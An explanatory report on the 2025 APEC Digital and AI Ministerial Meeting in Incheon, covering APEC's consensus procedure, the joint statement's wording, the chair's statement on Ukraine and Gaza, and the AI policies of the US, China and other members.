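# The 2025 APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting in Incheon, Korea

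## How Korea came to host an APEC meeting on AI

The APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting took place in Incheon, Korea, on 4 August 2025. Ministers and senior officials from all 21 members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum on trade and economic policy, discussed digital technology and artificial intelligence and adopted a joint statement by consensus. Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT; ICT is information and communications technology) hosted the meeting, and its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, chaired it.

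The United States and China both belong to APEC, and MSIT based its case for the meeting's importance on their membership. Asia Business Daily's *Adoption of Asia-Pacific AI and Digital Ministerial Declaration for Sustainable Growth* (2025) reported that the ministry considered the statement significant because the leading AI powers had agreed on directions for AI policy while competition among them was growing. The ministry was judging an event it had hosted, and how far such an agreement binds members depends on APEC's rules.

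### How APEC works

APEC began in 1989 as an informal dialogue and has had a secretariat in Singapore since 1993. APEC's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists its members as Australia, Brunei, Canada, Chile, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Korea, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Papua New Guinea, Peru, the Philippines, Russia, Singapore, Chinese Taipei, Thailand, the United States and Vietnam. APEC calls them "economies", officially because they deal with one another as economic entities. The word also lets Hong Kong and Taiwan (under the name Chinese Taipei) take part alongside China without the members having to settle their status.

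APEC members make non-binding decisions by consensus and take on no treaty obligations. *Consensus*, an explainer from Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry, traces the consensus rule to APEC's Seoul Declaration of 1991, which is unrelated to the 2024 AI declaration of the same name. According to APEC's *How we work*, the views of all members carry equal weight. Any single member can therefore keep a sentence out of a joint text. Matters on which members disagree can go into a chair's statement, which the host issues alone. Korea issued one in Incheon after some delegations raised Ukraine and Gaza, and in it the chair called consensus the forum's "most important tool" (APEC, 2025).

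APEC also has little money of its own. Members contribute a total of $5 million a year, which funds the secretariat and various projects. If members carry out what ministers agree to, they mostly pay for it from their own budgets.

Working groups of officials and experts, well below the ministers, do most of APEC's work. They share practices, run projects and draft recommendations, and report to senior officials. The senior officials meet several times a year, coordinate the whole programme and, according to APEC, report to their ministers. The leaders meet once a year and set the overall direction. The Telecommunications and Information Working Group (TELWG), which prepared the Incheon meeting, and the Digital Economy Steering Group (DESG) share the preparatory work on digital matters. Korea's plan for AI cooperation, the APEC AI Initiative, passed through these levels in 2025. Korean diplomats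 presented it to the two groups in July, ministers commended the work in August, and the leaders endorsed APEC's (2025) final text later in the year.

APEC's host changes every year: Peru in 2024, Korea in 2025 and China in 2026. The host names the chairs and sets the themes, which gives it considerable influence in a forum that decides by consensus. Korea used its year to revive a series of ministerial meetings that had lapsed for ten years.

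### An old series with a new mandate

In its news release, APEC (2025) called Incheon the "first-ever" Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting. Two Japanese ministries that took part count it as the eleventh TELMIN, APEC's series of meetings for ministers of telecommunications and information, and the first since Kuala Lumpur in 2015. Their accounts are *Results of APEC Digital AI Ministerial Meeting (TELMIN11)* (2025), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and *APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting (TELMIN 11) Held* (2025), from METI, the economy ministry. *參加亞太經濟合作（APEC）電信暨資訊工作小組第71次會議暨數位部長會議報告書* (黃, 葉 and 沈, 2025), a 143-page report in Chinese that Chinese Taipei's delegation wrote for its own government, uses the same number. It is one delegation's summary of all ten days of the working group and ministerial meetings.

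The Kuala Lumpur meeting of March 2015 drew around 200 delegates from 19 economies, according to VietnamPlus' *APEC telecommunications and information action plan endorsed*. APEC (2015) announced the outcome as a five-year plan for growth driven by the internet and listed its priorities as ICT innovation, a secure and trusted environment, regional economic integration, the digital and internet economy, and cooperation. AI does not appear in those headings. Ten years later, it was in the titles of the Incheon meeting and two of its three sessions. 黃 and colleagues also observed that members had spent a decade on infrastructure, digital transformation and security, and now wanted to discuss AI's effects on markets, regulation, jobs and well-being.

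The Incheon meeting can fairly be called "first-ever" for its name and its mandate on AI, but the series, the ministers' portfolios and the officials who prepared it were not new. The name was kept for the next meeting. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *APEC Advances Digital Cooperation Through a New Ministerial Statement* describes a second Digital and AI Ministerial, in Chengdu, China, in 2026.

Korea's timing was also convenient because APEC's existing digital plans were running out. The main one was the APEC Internet and Digital Economy Roadmap (AIDER), which has eleven key focus areas, including interoperability, the adoption of new technologies, trust and security, and inclusion. Each year the DESG gathers projects and reports from across APEC, sorts them under those areas and sends the result to senior officials, as in its progress report (APEC, 2024). In practice, APEC seems to use the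 roadmap at least as much to organize its reporting as to plan its work.

The work programme for carrying out AIDER ended in 2025. The roadmap's aims had no end date, but there was no agreed programme for pursuing them after 2025. In their Incheon statement (APEC, 2025), ministers recognised the need for a new approach. TELWG's action plan covered 2021 to 2025, and in Incheon its officials were working on a successor for 2026 to 2030 that needed approval by the end of the year. This made 2025 an especially good year for a host that wanted to give AI a permanent place in APEC's work.

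### Korea's agenda and its own policy

MSIT gave the meeting the theme "Digital and AI Transformation toward Prosperity and Sustainable Growth for All" and split it into three sessions. The first was on innovation to address challenges, meaning the use of AI to raise productivity and cope with social problems such as ageing. The second was on "universal and meaningful" connectivity. The word "meaningful" matters because a network is of little use to people who cannot afford it or do not know what to do with it. The third was on a safe and trustworthy digital and AI ecosystem, where the main concerns were deepfakes and misinformation, according to Asia Business Daily.

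Bae hoped the meeting would be a milestone on the way to "AI for all". The phrase was already a slogan in Korea for a domestic programme to make AI easy for anyone to use in daily life and to extend support to small and medium-sized companies. Korea's delegates spent a good part of the week explaining that policy, and 黃 and colleagues recorded it in some detail.

MSIT put computing power first. It planned to secure 18,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models) by the end of 2026 and offer them through a national AI computing centre. It also planned to change the rules on tax, electricity and land to attract private data centres. A separate project would give selected research teams data and GPUs to build large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. The government called the network of chips and data centres the "AI Highway", and in a keynote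 at the end of the week MSIT compared it to the motorways of the 1970s and the broadband of the 1990s.

In addition to its building programme, Korea had passed the AI Framework Act of 2024. The Act provides for a national AI strategy, a presidential committee on AI and an AI safety institute, and it sets rules for high-risk and generative systems, including transparency duties. Korea told the ministers that it was the second law of its kind in the world. The Act did not take effect until 22 January 2026, after the ministers met, but the AI Safety Institute was already operating at the time of the meeting. Its task was to bring companies, universities and research bodies together on AI risks. Korea also pointed to the Seoul Declaration from the AI summit it hosted in 2024. An MSIT official summed up the declaration as safety, innovation and inclusion.

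Korea was thus presenting itself as a model of how to build AI quickly and regulate it too. But at a cloud computing workshop on 31 July, Ji Eun Chung, chief executive of the Korean start-up CODIT, complained that government bodies may use only cloud services with a local certificate. Start-ups with both public and private customers often have to run two separate systems, and some, Chung said, had moved to the United States, Singapore or Japan. Chung has a commercial interest in looser rules, but the complaint concerned the small companies that "AI for All" was supposed to help.

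### Ten days in Incheon

The ministers' day came near the end of a long programme, most of which belonged to officials.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28–29 July | Workshops on technology for older people and on broadband in underserved areas; joint session of TELWG and DESG |
| 30 July | Opening plenary of TELWG's 71st meeting; workshops on AI applications and AI skills |
| 31 July–1 August | TELWG's steering groups; workshops on cloud computing, radio spectrum and digital inclusion of older people |
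| 2 August | Drafting session on the ministerial statement |
| 3 August | Closing plenary of TELWG |
| 4 August | Ministerial meeting |
| 5 August | Global Digital and AI Forum |
| 6 August | Bilateral meetings |

Hayun Kang of the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a policy research body, chaired TELWG with Clare Spring of Australia's infrastructure department. The larger members used the workshops to promote their own topics. A team from Waseda University in Japan ran the workshop on ageing, a Chinese official chaired the session on AI skills, and the head of the US delegation to TELWG opened the workshop on cloud computing.

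黃 and colleagues count 15 economies at the working group and list Chile, Hong Kong, Mexico, New Zealand, Vietnam and Russia as absent. That count may be wrong, since they also record Russia objecting in the plenary to a plan to merge TELWG's subgroups. Every source reports that all 21 economies attended the ministerial, two more than VietnamPlus counted in Kuala Lumpur.

Few of the largest members sent a minister in the strict sense. The United States sent Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, whose rank MSIT treated as ministerial. China sent a vice minister of industry and information technology. Japan sent Imagawa Takuo, vice minister for international affairs at the communications ministry, and Shibuya Toshihiko, a deputy director-general at METI. Hong Kong sent Sun Dong, its secretary for innovation, technology and industry. The Innovation,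 Technology and Industry Bureau's *SITI attends APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting in Incheon, Korea* (2025) summarises his speech. Chinese Taipei sent Huang Yen-nun, its digital minister at the time and the first-named author of the delegation report.

The day at the Songdo Convensia centre opened with reports from Yoon Seongmee, chair of APEC's senior officials that year; Eduardo Pedrosa, APEC's executive director; and Janet de Silva of the APEC Business Advisory Council, the forum's formal channel for companies. Seventeen economies then spoke in the session on innovation, eleven in the one on safety and trust, and only eight in the one on connectivity, which had been the main subject for telecommunications ministers. These numbers fit the shift since 2015, though they may partly reflect how the organisers allotted the time.

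Companies joined on 5 August for the Global Digital and AI Forum, which MSIT and the World Bank hosted at a hotel in Incheon. In the World Bank's *Korea Holds Inaugural APEC Digital & AI Forum*, Sangbu Kim, the bank's vice president for digital, described a choice between AI as "a force for inclusion or a driver of fragmentation". Asia Business Daily's *Minister Baek Kyunghoon* lists the speakers in order. After a keynote from MSIT, speakers from Google, SK, Amazon Web Services and the Taiwanese security firm CyCraft discussed connectivity and resilience. China's vice minister then gave a keynote on digital public services, followed by a panel with LG CNS, a Korean industry agency and the World Bank. Kratsios gave the keynote of the last session, on AI innovation, followed by a panel with Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and the Korean chip designer Rebellions. Although the Korean hosts gave the United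 States and China a keynote each, 黃 and colleagues, who divide the Forum into two halves, mention only the American one.

Nineteen companies had stands at the exhibition next door. Korean firms such as Naver, Kakao, SK Telecom and Furiosa AI showed language models, interpreting software and chips beside Google, Meta, Visa and Walmart. American companies also met delegations at smaller events. Before the Forum opened, Meta and the Linux Foundation hosted a breakfast on open-source AI, and Amazon's satellite business hosted another for ministers and heads of delegation, where its representative asked for lighter licensing of satellite terminals.

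Governments also held meetings on the sidelines. Imagawa met Kratsios, Korea's vice minister of science Ryu Je Myung, and Ismail, the secretary general of Indonesia's digital ministry. Shibuya joined the meeting with Kratsios. Chinese Taipei's delegation met the US APEC centre, which represents the interests of American companies, to discuss cross-border data flows, the recruitment of engineers and online fraud.

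## How the ministerial statement was negotiated and what it says

Officials finished the joint statement before the ministers met. Hayun Kang, the Korean co-chair of TELWG, ran the drafting. According to the Chinese Taipei delegation's report by 黃 and colleagues, which is the fullest account, Kang first held three online meetings in which officials went through the draft paragraph by paragraph and proposed changes. They did the same in person for a full day on 2 August and agreed on the key issues after several rounds of discussion. The delegation also lists the statement among the decisions of TELWG, which closed its meeting on 3 August. The ministers adopted the text on 4 August, so their speeches probably did not affect the wording.

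What the officials argued about is much less clear. Bae told reporters that "differing policy priorities and geopolitical differences" had made agreement difficult, according to Asia Business Daily. In *APEC AI ministerial meeting reaches joint statement in welcome sign*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex, Yoo (2025) writes that Bae mentioned disagreements over some expressions, which delegates then resolved. Neither Bae nor 黃 and colleagues identify the expressions or the members that objected to them.

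### The fourteen paragraphs

The statement that APEC published has five introductory paragraphs, two on innovation, two on connectivity, one on safety and trust, and four on follow-up.

In the introduction, ministers reaffirm the Putrajaya Vision 2040, APEC's long-term programme for an open and peaceful region, and describe AI and broadband as key drivers of digital transformation. They add that people should use technology responsibly and reduce its risks, while "being responsive to the specific needs of individual economies". That phrase leaves each government considerable room to decide what responsible use means in its own economy.

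The innovation paragraphs are mostly about adopting technology. Ministers call for the secure and responsible use of a broad range of technologies to raise productivity and make economies more resilient. They accept that this affects workers, and ask for a "proactive, balanced, and human-centered approach" to employment, education and training, including lifelong learning. They also support sharing information on policies that make cross-border trade and investment easier. They do not discuss which jobs AI might displace or who should pay for retraining.

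On connectivity, ministers want to close digital divides both between and within economies. Within Indonesia, for example, 79.5% of the population used the internet but 86% of schools had no fixed broadband, its officials told TELWG that week. The statement proposes training in digital skills, cooperation among members, and affordable, resilient networks that governments develop with private companies. Ministers also recommend that members upgrade their infrastructure in an "energy and resource efficient manner" to meet the growing demand for data. This is the closest they come to addressing the electricity consumption of data centres, which the statement does not mention by name.

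Ministers address safety and trust only in the tenth paragraph. They emphasise the importance of "robust policy and risk management strategies" to protect businesses, individuals and workers from digital threats, so that people have the confidence to take full advantage of new technology. They therefore present safety mainly as a condition for adoption, and do not separately discuss in that paragraph what highly capable AI systems might do wrong.

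Although the ministerial statement has AI in its title, little of it is specific to AI. The phrase "ICT and digital technologies such as AI" appears once in each of five paragraphs, and most of the recommendations would apply equally to cloud computing or mobile payments. Only the passage on Korea's AI Initiative applies to AI alone.

The last four paragraphs deal with follow-up. Ministers expect TELWG and DESG to "continue to deliver meaningful outcomes". But TELWG's chair had just warned members that the group would automatically cease to exist unless they completed its new action plan and terms of reference by December. Russia had promised a draft of the terms of reference within two weeks.

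Ministers then note five older APEC plans, on subjects from connectivity to the informal economy, and turn to AIDER. They want a new approach for the years after 2025 but do not say who should write it or by when. They commend Korea's work on an AI initiative "by the end of the year", the only deadline for new work in the text. The leaders met that deadline on 1 November, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee*. The ministers close by thanking Korea and hoping that each member will develop its own initiatives to support the statement.

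### How much the verbs promise

The verbs in a consensus statement matter more than the nouns, because nearly any subject can be included if the verb is weak enough. The table sorts the main verbs from weakest to strongest by their ordinary meaning, since APEC has not ranked them.

| Wording | Example | What it asks of members |
|---|---|---|
| "recognize", "believe", "note" | Universal and meaningful connectivity is more important than ever (paragraph 8) | Nothing beyond sharing the view |
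| "support", "emphasize" | Sharing information on digital policy (paragraph 7) | Goodwill towards the work |
| "encourage" | Using AI and other technologies for growth (paragraph 7) | A voluntary step, which each member chooses |
| "call for", "recommend" | "Appropriate measures" to upgrade digital infrastructure (paragraph 9) | Firmer advice, though each member decides what is appropriate |
| "will continue" | Cooperation on data flows (paragraph 10) | Carrying on with existing work |
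| "commit to exploring" | "Collaborative approaches" to using digital innovations (paragraph 13) | Looking into options |

Most of the sentences fall in the upper half of the table. Ministers make promises about their own conduct in only three places. In the introduction, they "reiterate" a commitment to the Putrajaya Vision that APEC had made years before. They also promise to continue cooperating on data. The third promise uses the strongest verb in the statement, "commit", but the ministers commit only to exploring collaborative approaches, so a government could keep this promise and still reject every approach it explored.

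Officials described the outcome in stronger terms than the statement uses. APEC (2025) summarized it as a "collective commitment" to responsible digital transformation and trusted AI. That may be a fair description of the mood, but the ministers never use the verb "commit" for trusted AI. According to Asia Business Daily, Bae went further and told reporters that the meeting had laid the groundwork for regular high-level talks on digital policy and AI in APEC, and that joint research and work on international standards would follow. The statement doesn't schedule further ministerial meetings or mention joint research or standards. The plan for the 2026 meeting came from China, which told TELWG about it.

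### One sentence in full: data flows

The sentence on data at the end of paragraph 10 concerns one of the harder subjects in digital trade. Companies that operate in several countries generally want to store and process data wherever it suits them, but governments often restrict this to protect privacy or national security. In Incheon, the American delegation told TELWG that it supported cross-border data flows, and a council of American companies asked for the same.

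The ministers write that they will continue working together towards "facilitating the flow of data and strengthening consumer and business trust in digital transactions".

The ministers promise to "continue" cooperating on making data flow more easily, which doesn't require them to start anything new and is a weaker promise than letting data flow. They do not say whether they mean personal data, business data or both, and the words "free" and "cross-border" do not appear. The same sentence makes trust an equal aim. A government that keeps personal data at home can argue that its restrictions build consumer trust, and a government that opposes such restrictions can cite the promise on data flows, so both can sign without changing their laws.

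The same fourteen words appear in the Putrajaya Vision 2040, which all 21 APEC members had already accepted in 2020. The officials in Incheon changed little more than the opening, from a promise to "cooperate" to a promise to continue cooperating.

AIDER, the older roadmap, lists the "free flow of information and data" as a focus area, with the qualification that members must respect "applicable domestic laws and regulations". The Incheon sentence states neither the goal nor the exception as clearly. It is hard to say that either text binds members more than the other, since a government could invoke its domestic law against the roadmap whenever it wished.

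Existing cooperation was also fairly limited. In its 2024 progress report on the roadmap, APEC acknowledged that there were "not many projects" under this heading. It pointed instead to a subgroup on data privacy, where members share practices and discuss the APEC Cross Border Privacy Rules, a voluntary scheme that certifies how companies handle personal data. The ministers presumably agreed to continue this sort of work. Asia Business Daily described the passage as a call for cooperation to expand the whole AI ecosystem by easing data flows, but the ministers do not link the two.

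### From Korea's session titles to the final headings

The statement's three parts match the three sessions of the ministerial, but their headings differ from the session titles. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reported the session titles below after the meeting.

| Korea's session title | Heading in the statement |
|---|---|
| Facilitating Digital and AI Innovation to Address Challenges | Facilitating Digital and AI Innovation to Address Socio-economic Challenges |
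| Enhancing Universal and Meaningful Digital Connectivity | Enhancing Digital Connectivity for All |
| Creating a Safe and Trustworthy Digital and AI Ecosystem | Creating a Safe, Secure and Reliable Digital and AI Ecosystem |

"Universal and meaningful" is missing from the second heading and "trustworthy" from the third, but paragraph 8 includes "universal and meaningful digital connectivity" and paragraph 10 lists "trustworthiness" with safety, security, accessibility and reliability. If anyone wanted the words out of the headings, they evidently accepted them in the body.

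The word "inclusive" occurs once in the statement, in the title of the La Serena Roadmap for Women and Inclusive Growth, a plan for 2019 to 2030 that ministers only note. The statement mentions women nowhere else. Yet inclusion had been a standard term in APEC, and the Putrajaya Vision has a section on "Inclusive Growth". Asia Business Daily, reporting an MSIT announcement, gave the meeting's theme as "Digital and AI Transformation for Inclusive Prosperity and Sustainable Growth", whereas the official English theme has prosperity and sustainable growth "for All". *Minister Yennun Huang Led the Delegation to APEC Digital and AI Ministerial* (2025), from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, quotes the official English title and then describes the meeting's aim as "inclusive and sustainable growth".

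None of these accounts gives a reason for the wording, so they don't establish that it reflects a political dispute. The newspaper published its English version with the help of AI translation, and the Korean and English themes may have differed from the start. The statement still addresses people at risk of being left out, with references to accessibility, affordable networks and the barriers that keep individuals from taking part in the digital economy.

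### What the ministers left out

The statement is not binding, because APEC does not make binding rules, but it also leaves out measures that a voluntary text could have included. Ministers suggest no duties for companies that develop AI, even as good practice. They do not propose testing advanced models before release or comparing results afterwards. They name no AI safety institute, although Korea had one and Singapore had described its own testing scheme to officials a few days earlier. They offer no money, set no targets for connectivity or skills, and ask nobody to report on progress.

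Some of the statement's omissions are more surprising because they concern uncontroversial problems. TELWG's security subgroup spent much of its 31 July meeting on online fraud. The APEC Business Advisory Council told the subgroup that scams had cost more than $1 trillion in 2024, and five members compared their countermeasures. The United States wanted an APEC-level mechanism for governments and companies to share information on fraud. The statement covers all this only with the phrase "a range of digital threats". It also does not name deepfakes or misinformation, which Korea had made a main concern of the third session.

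General wording is easier to agree on in a forum where any member can block a sentence, because a more specific proposal may give more governments a reason to refuse it. But it also leaves outsiders with almost nothing to check members' actions against. Apart from the AI Initiative, which has a deadline, it is hard to think of anything a member could do or fail to do that would clearly conflict with the text.

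### The chair's statement on Ukraine and Gaza

The war in Ukraine came up in the first session on 4 August. According to 黃 and colleagues, representatives of Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand condemned Russia in speeches that were otherwise about digital policy. Australia's representative opened with the war and said the invasion had damaged the goals of peace and prosperity. Canada's representative called the war unprovoked and unjustifiable, and New Zealand's called it illegal.

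Russia's representative answered that APEC was a consensus-based forum for economic and technical cooperation, and that geopolitics did not belong there. The representative said Russia did not accept such remarks at APEC, and condemned members who, in its view, were damaging APEC's work with divisive behaviour and zero-sum games. The delegation's summary of the Russian speech does not mention AI. That summary is the only source for the details of this exchange. Japan's communications ministry, for example, omitted Ukraine from its account of what Imagawa said.

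Russia would have had to consent to any condemnation of the war in the joint statement, and the four governments that had just raised the war would have had to consent to a sentence saying that APEC should stay out of such matters. Korea instead put the subject in a separate chair's statement, so all 21 members could adopt a joint statement that did not mention the war.

The chair's statement has three sentences. In the first, APEC records that some delegations "expressed their views on the situations in Ukraine and in Gaza". In the second, other members "acknowledged" that settling geopolitical and security disputes is not APEC's job. In the third, the chair appeals to consensus. Korea did not name the delegations or describe their views, so readers cannot tell from the text that anyone condemned Russia. The verb "acknowledged" also slightly favours the second group, since it presents their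 position as fact rather than opinion.

APEC (2025) had already published these sentences word for word after the trade ministers' meeting in Jeju in May, so Korea did not write them for Incheon. Korea used them again after APEC's food security meeting on 10 August and its finance ministers' meeting on 21 October. They are therefore poor evidence of what delegates said at any one meeting. 黃 and colleagues record no remark about Gaza in Incheon. Either a delegation made one and the summary omits it, or Korea reused wording that had worked before.

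By the end of October the wording had become vaguer still. APEC's (2025) version for the ministerial meeting in Gyeongju refers only to "the complex geopolitical environment" and does not mention Ukraine or Gaza. At the leaders' summit that followed, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued their own joint statement against the Russian invasion, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *APEC Declaration Hints at a Changing Indo-Pacific*. The United States did not endorse it, and Japan, which had condemned Russia in Incheon, did not join the three countries.

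## What the United States, China and other members said

The White House published Michael Kratsios's main speech in full, so the American position in Incheon is easier to study than any other. For most members, the record is a paragraph or two by 黃 and colleagues, whose summaries contain some slips, such as crediting the United States with an "AI Framework Act", which is the name of Korea's law.

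### The American offer

Kratsios gave the speech at the Global Digital and AI Forum on 5 August, the day after ministers adopted their statement. The White House nevertheless named the speech after the ministerial meeting. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025), he presented his visit as an effort to sell American AI. The White House had published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, and President Trump had then signed an order to promote exports of American AI, which Kratsios gave as his reason for coming ("That is why I am here today").

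The order led to the American AI Exports Program, under which American companies propose packages covering the "full stack", every layer an AI service needs. A package could include chips and servers, data centre storage, cloud services, systems for preparing data, models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The government would help pay for priority packages "as needed". Kratsios listed tools including loans and guarantees, equity stakes, insurance against political risk, and help with technical work and feasibility studies.

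He began his case for buying by arguing that the new industrial revolution lies more in what people do with AI than in the most advanced systems themselves, so governments could gain from technology already on sale. He then argued that American companies led the field and that rival systems were built on American models and discoveries. If the next breakthroughs also came from America, he said, countries would want American infrastructure "already in place" to use them.

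Kratsios offered assurances to governments that might reasonably worry about depending on a foreign supplier. He promised buyers "AI sovereignty, data privacy, and technical customization", and said that American property rights, freedom and even "endless lawsuits" would protect them. He also backed open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and acknowledged that governments with sensitive data cannot always use a closed model.

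The open-weight part of this answer is the most convincing, because a ministry can keep running such a model on its own machines whatever the developer does later. But the chips, cloud services and security updates in the package come from companies under American law, and Kratsios did not guarantee that a future administration would let those companies keep supplying a customer it had fallen out with.

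He ended by saying that APEC members could follow "the European model of fear and overregulation" and be left behind, or they could "make a deal". The two options are compatible. Korea, the host, had passed a broad AI law and was also spending heavily on chips and data centres. Members also didn't have to choose one supplier. Indonesia told TELWG that its AI training centres worked with both Chinese and American companies.

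Yoo (2025), in *'Take our offered handshake' and get US AI exports*, noted that Kratsios avoided mentioning China directly. But Kratsios seemed to mean China when he spoke of "old and mighty countries" with many past achievements, of competitors who were "still only following", and of states that try to direct "an industrial and scientific machine".

### American officials in the other meetings

The United States had presented much of this case to ministers on 4 August. In the session on innovation, according to 黃 and colleagues, its representative opposed overly cautious regulation and described orders to speed up permits for data centres and remove climate requirements. In the session on safety and trust, the representative said that AI must be trustworthy and seek objective truth, and that adversaries must not be able to misuse or steal advanced technology. The United States held that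 technical standards could be aligned globally but governance should be local. 黃 and colleagues do not list the United States as a speaker on connectivity.

Kratsios explained the US position on regulation at a breakfast that morning, which the National Foreign Trade Council, an American business association, held with Google's support. He wanted rules for each industry instead of a single global framework. He said NIST, the US standards institute, would help develop ways of evaluating AI that are consistent across countries.

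Singapore's Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, also favoured safeguards by sector and compared them to safety standards for cars. But Catherine Song, who runs the health start-up Soundable Health, complained that fragmented rules were already a heavy burden and asked for coordination across borders. The American approach of sector rules may fit each industry better, but a small company that sells in ten countries could face ten versions of them.

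Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, shared the stage with Kratsios at the breakfast. The Americans told buyers that exports did not conflict with national security because a world that ran on American technology would be safer, but that rules were still needed to prevent the misuse of sensitive technology.

On 5 August Kratsios also met Bae. Lee reports in *MSIT Minister Bae meets with head of the White House OSTP* that they discussed AI infrastructure, quantum technology, biotechnology, nuclear power and protecting research from theft. Bae hoped that a coming summit between the two presidents would turn the talks into a "Strategic Technology Initiative", and proposed an early meeting of the countries' joint science committee. On 29 October 2025 the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum on AI and other technologies.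 The United States had already signed agreements of the same name with Britain and Japan, so the deal was probably based more on an American template than on Bae's proposal.

### What became of the export programme

Kratsios said in August 2025 that the clock was ticking, but the programme took more than a year to reach individual sales. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had received 78 applications, three times as many as it expected, the news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials were also worried about a staff shortage. In November the department announced the first 33 packages and said that companies could apply for help with specific export deals from 30 November, according to 新浪网's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026).

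By then the programme had a new name. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, explains that "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence" and that the chosen groups get priority when the government reviews their exports. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes a centre that the department is also setting up as the main gateway for these sales. Any federal assistance is conditional, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (2026), so financial help is less certain than the list in the speech may have suggested.

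The programme's effect is disputed. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the government should use it as a tool of economic statecraft rather than simply approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. They wrote before the 33 packages were chosen, but the selection does not settle the dispute. Evidence that the programme had worked would be a sale to a buyer who otherwise could not have financed the purchase or would have bought from a Chinese supplier.

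In August 2026 the US State Department launched a separate scheme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). But in November, while it was choosing the packages, the Commerce Department restricted chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and required licences for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule illustrates the risk for buyers that Kratsios's promise of sovereignty did not rule out.

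### China's position

China said much less to the ministers. 黃 and colleagues list it as a speaker only in the session on innovation, where its representative promised more digital infrastructure and stronger support for AI in manufacturing, health care and education. They quote a total of 5.45 million 5G base stations, but elsewhere in the report they give 4.55 million for June 2025 and "more than 4.5 million", so 5.45 million is probably 4.55 million with two digits swapped.

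The Chinese vice minister in Incheon was Xiong Jijun, according to Hong Kong's Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau. Asia Business Daily lists the vice minister as a Forum keynote speaker on digital public services, a much less contentious subject than Kratsios's. 黃 and colleagues do not mention the keynote.

Chinese officials were more active in the working group. They described "East Data, West Computing", which builds eight computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters in the west of the country to serve the crowded cities of the east. They also presented "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through industry and public services, and called on members to cooperate on standards and on advancing AI governance.

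China also put forward three projects of its own:

- One would promote the secure development of AI through a workshop on policy problems, good practice and technical advances. The Chinese title promises "inclusive growth", whereas the English one has "economic growth".
- A second would help small companies protect themselves from cyberattacks as they adopt AI.
- The third would collect case studies of AI in manufacturing and turn them into recommendations. Hong Kong, Indonesia and Malaysia agreed to co-sponsor it.

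黃 and colleagues record that members were still reviewing the first two and could send comments until 19 August. All three were modest and would mainly produce workshops and reports. But the first shows that China was interested in AI safety, even though it did not speak in the ministers' session on the subject. The timing also suited China, which would host APEC in 2026 and could hold the safety workshop at home.

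China told the working group that it had issued an International AI Open Source Cooperation Initiative to encourage developers to share their work. Its position was close to Kratsios's, at least on whether open models are desirable. According to Ma and Chen (2025), in *AI ties with APEC members in focus*, Zhang Xiaolei of the Chinese industry ministry said in October 2025 that priorities for work with APEC members included implementing policy, sharing experience and training talent. These priorities were again practical and gave other members little to object to.

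### Rules, testing and a lighter touch

Japan wanted international rules that companies would follow voluntarily. As chair of the G7 in 2023, it had started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, added a reporting framework through which developers assess their own compliance and publish the results. Imagawa told the ministers that these practices should spread beyond the G7 and the OECD, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Most APEC members belong to neither group. The framework makes companies easier to compare, but its reliability depends on how candidly they assess themselves.

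Japan had passed an AI law in May 2025 and was preparing a basic plan under a headquarters led by the prime minister. According to METI, Shibuya told the ministers that Japan would concentrate on fields where it was already strong, including robotics, cars and pop culture.

Singapore put more weight on testing. Its framework covers four risks of generative AI: invented answers, undesirable output, leaks of information, and prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. A pilot that began in 2025 paired organisations that use AI with specialist testers, and more than 30 organisations took part. Singapore also leads work on AI governance in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which has extended its guidance to generative AI. One ASEAN project is building test data in several regional languages, because a model that works well in English may not work well in Thai or Malay.

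Mexico went furthest towards compulsory rules. According to 黃 and colleagues, it supported mandatory algorithmic impact assessments, in which an organisation examines how an automated system could treat people unfairly or expose their data. Mexico also wanted members to harmonise their regulation and technical standards. Chile was introducing legal requirements for transparency and human oversight, and Peru had passed a law to promote AI in public administration. Some APEC members, and not only the richest, were moving towards the sort of regulation that Kratsios warned against.

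New Zealand was closer to the American view. It promised light regulation based on principles, so that investors would know what to expect, and offered companies a 15% tax credit for research and development. Australia relied on a voluntary AI safety standard.

Malaysia also spoke of light regulation when describing its efforts to attract technology companies. Since January 2025, however, it had required messaging and social media platforms with at least 8 million users in the country to have a licence, and it was considering compulsory labels for content made by AI.

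### Access to computing and local languages

Several developing members were more concerned with getting access to the technology than with how to regulate it. Vietnam asked for training, technology transfer, shared access to computing power, and data in a wider range of languages so that its own would survive in digital form. It also wanted common principles and technical standards. It hoped to become a regional AI centre by 2030 and planned to spend up to 3% of GDP on research and development.

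Papua New Guinea asked for help with more basic needs: regional infrastructure, digital skills and secure cross-border trade. It said connectivity was of little value unless it brought education, health care and public services to rural people. The Philippines wanted computing power within the country and a national dataset that reflected local languages and culture.

Kratsios's packages could meet some of these needs, especially with cheap finance. But a company's export package does not automatically transfer skills, and Vietnam's request for shared computing is different from an offer to sell it.

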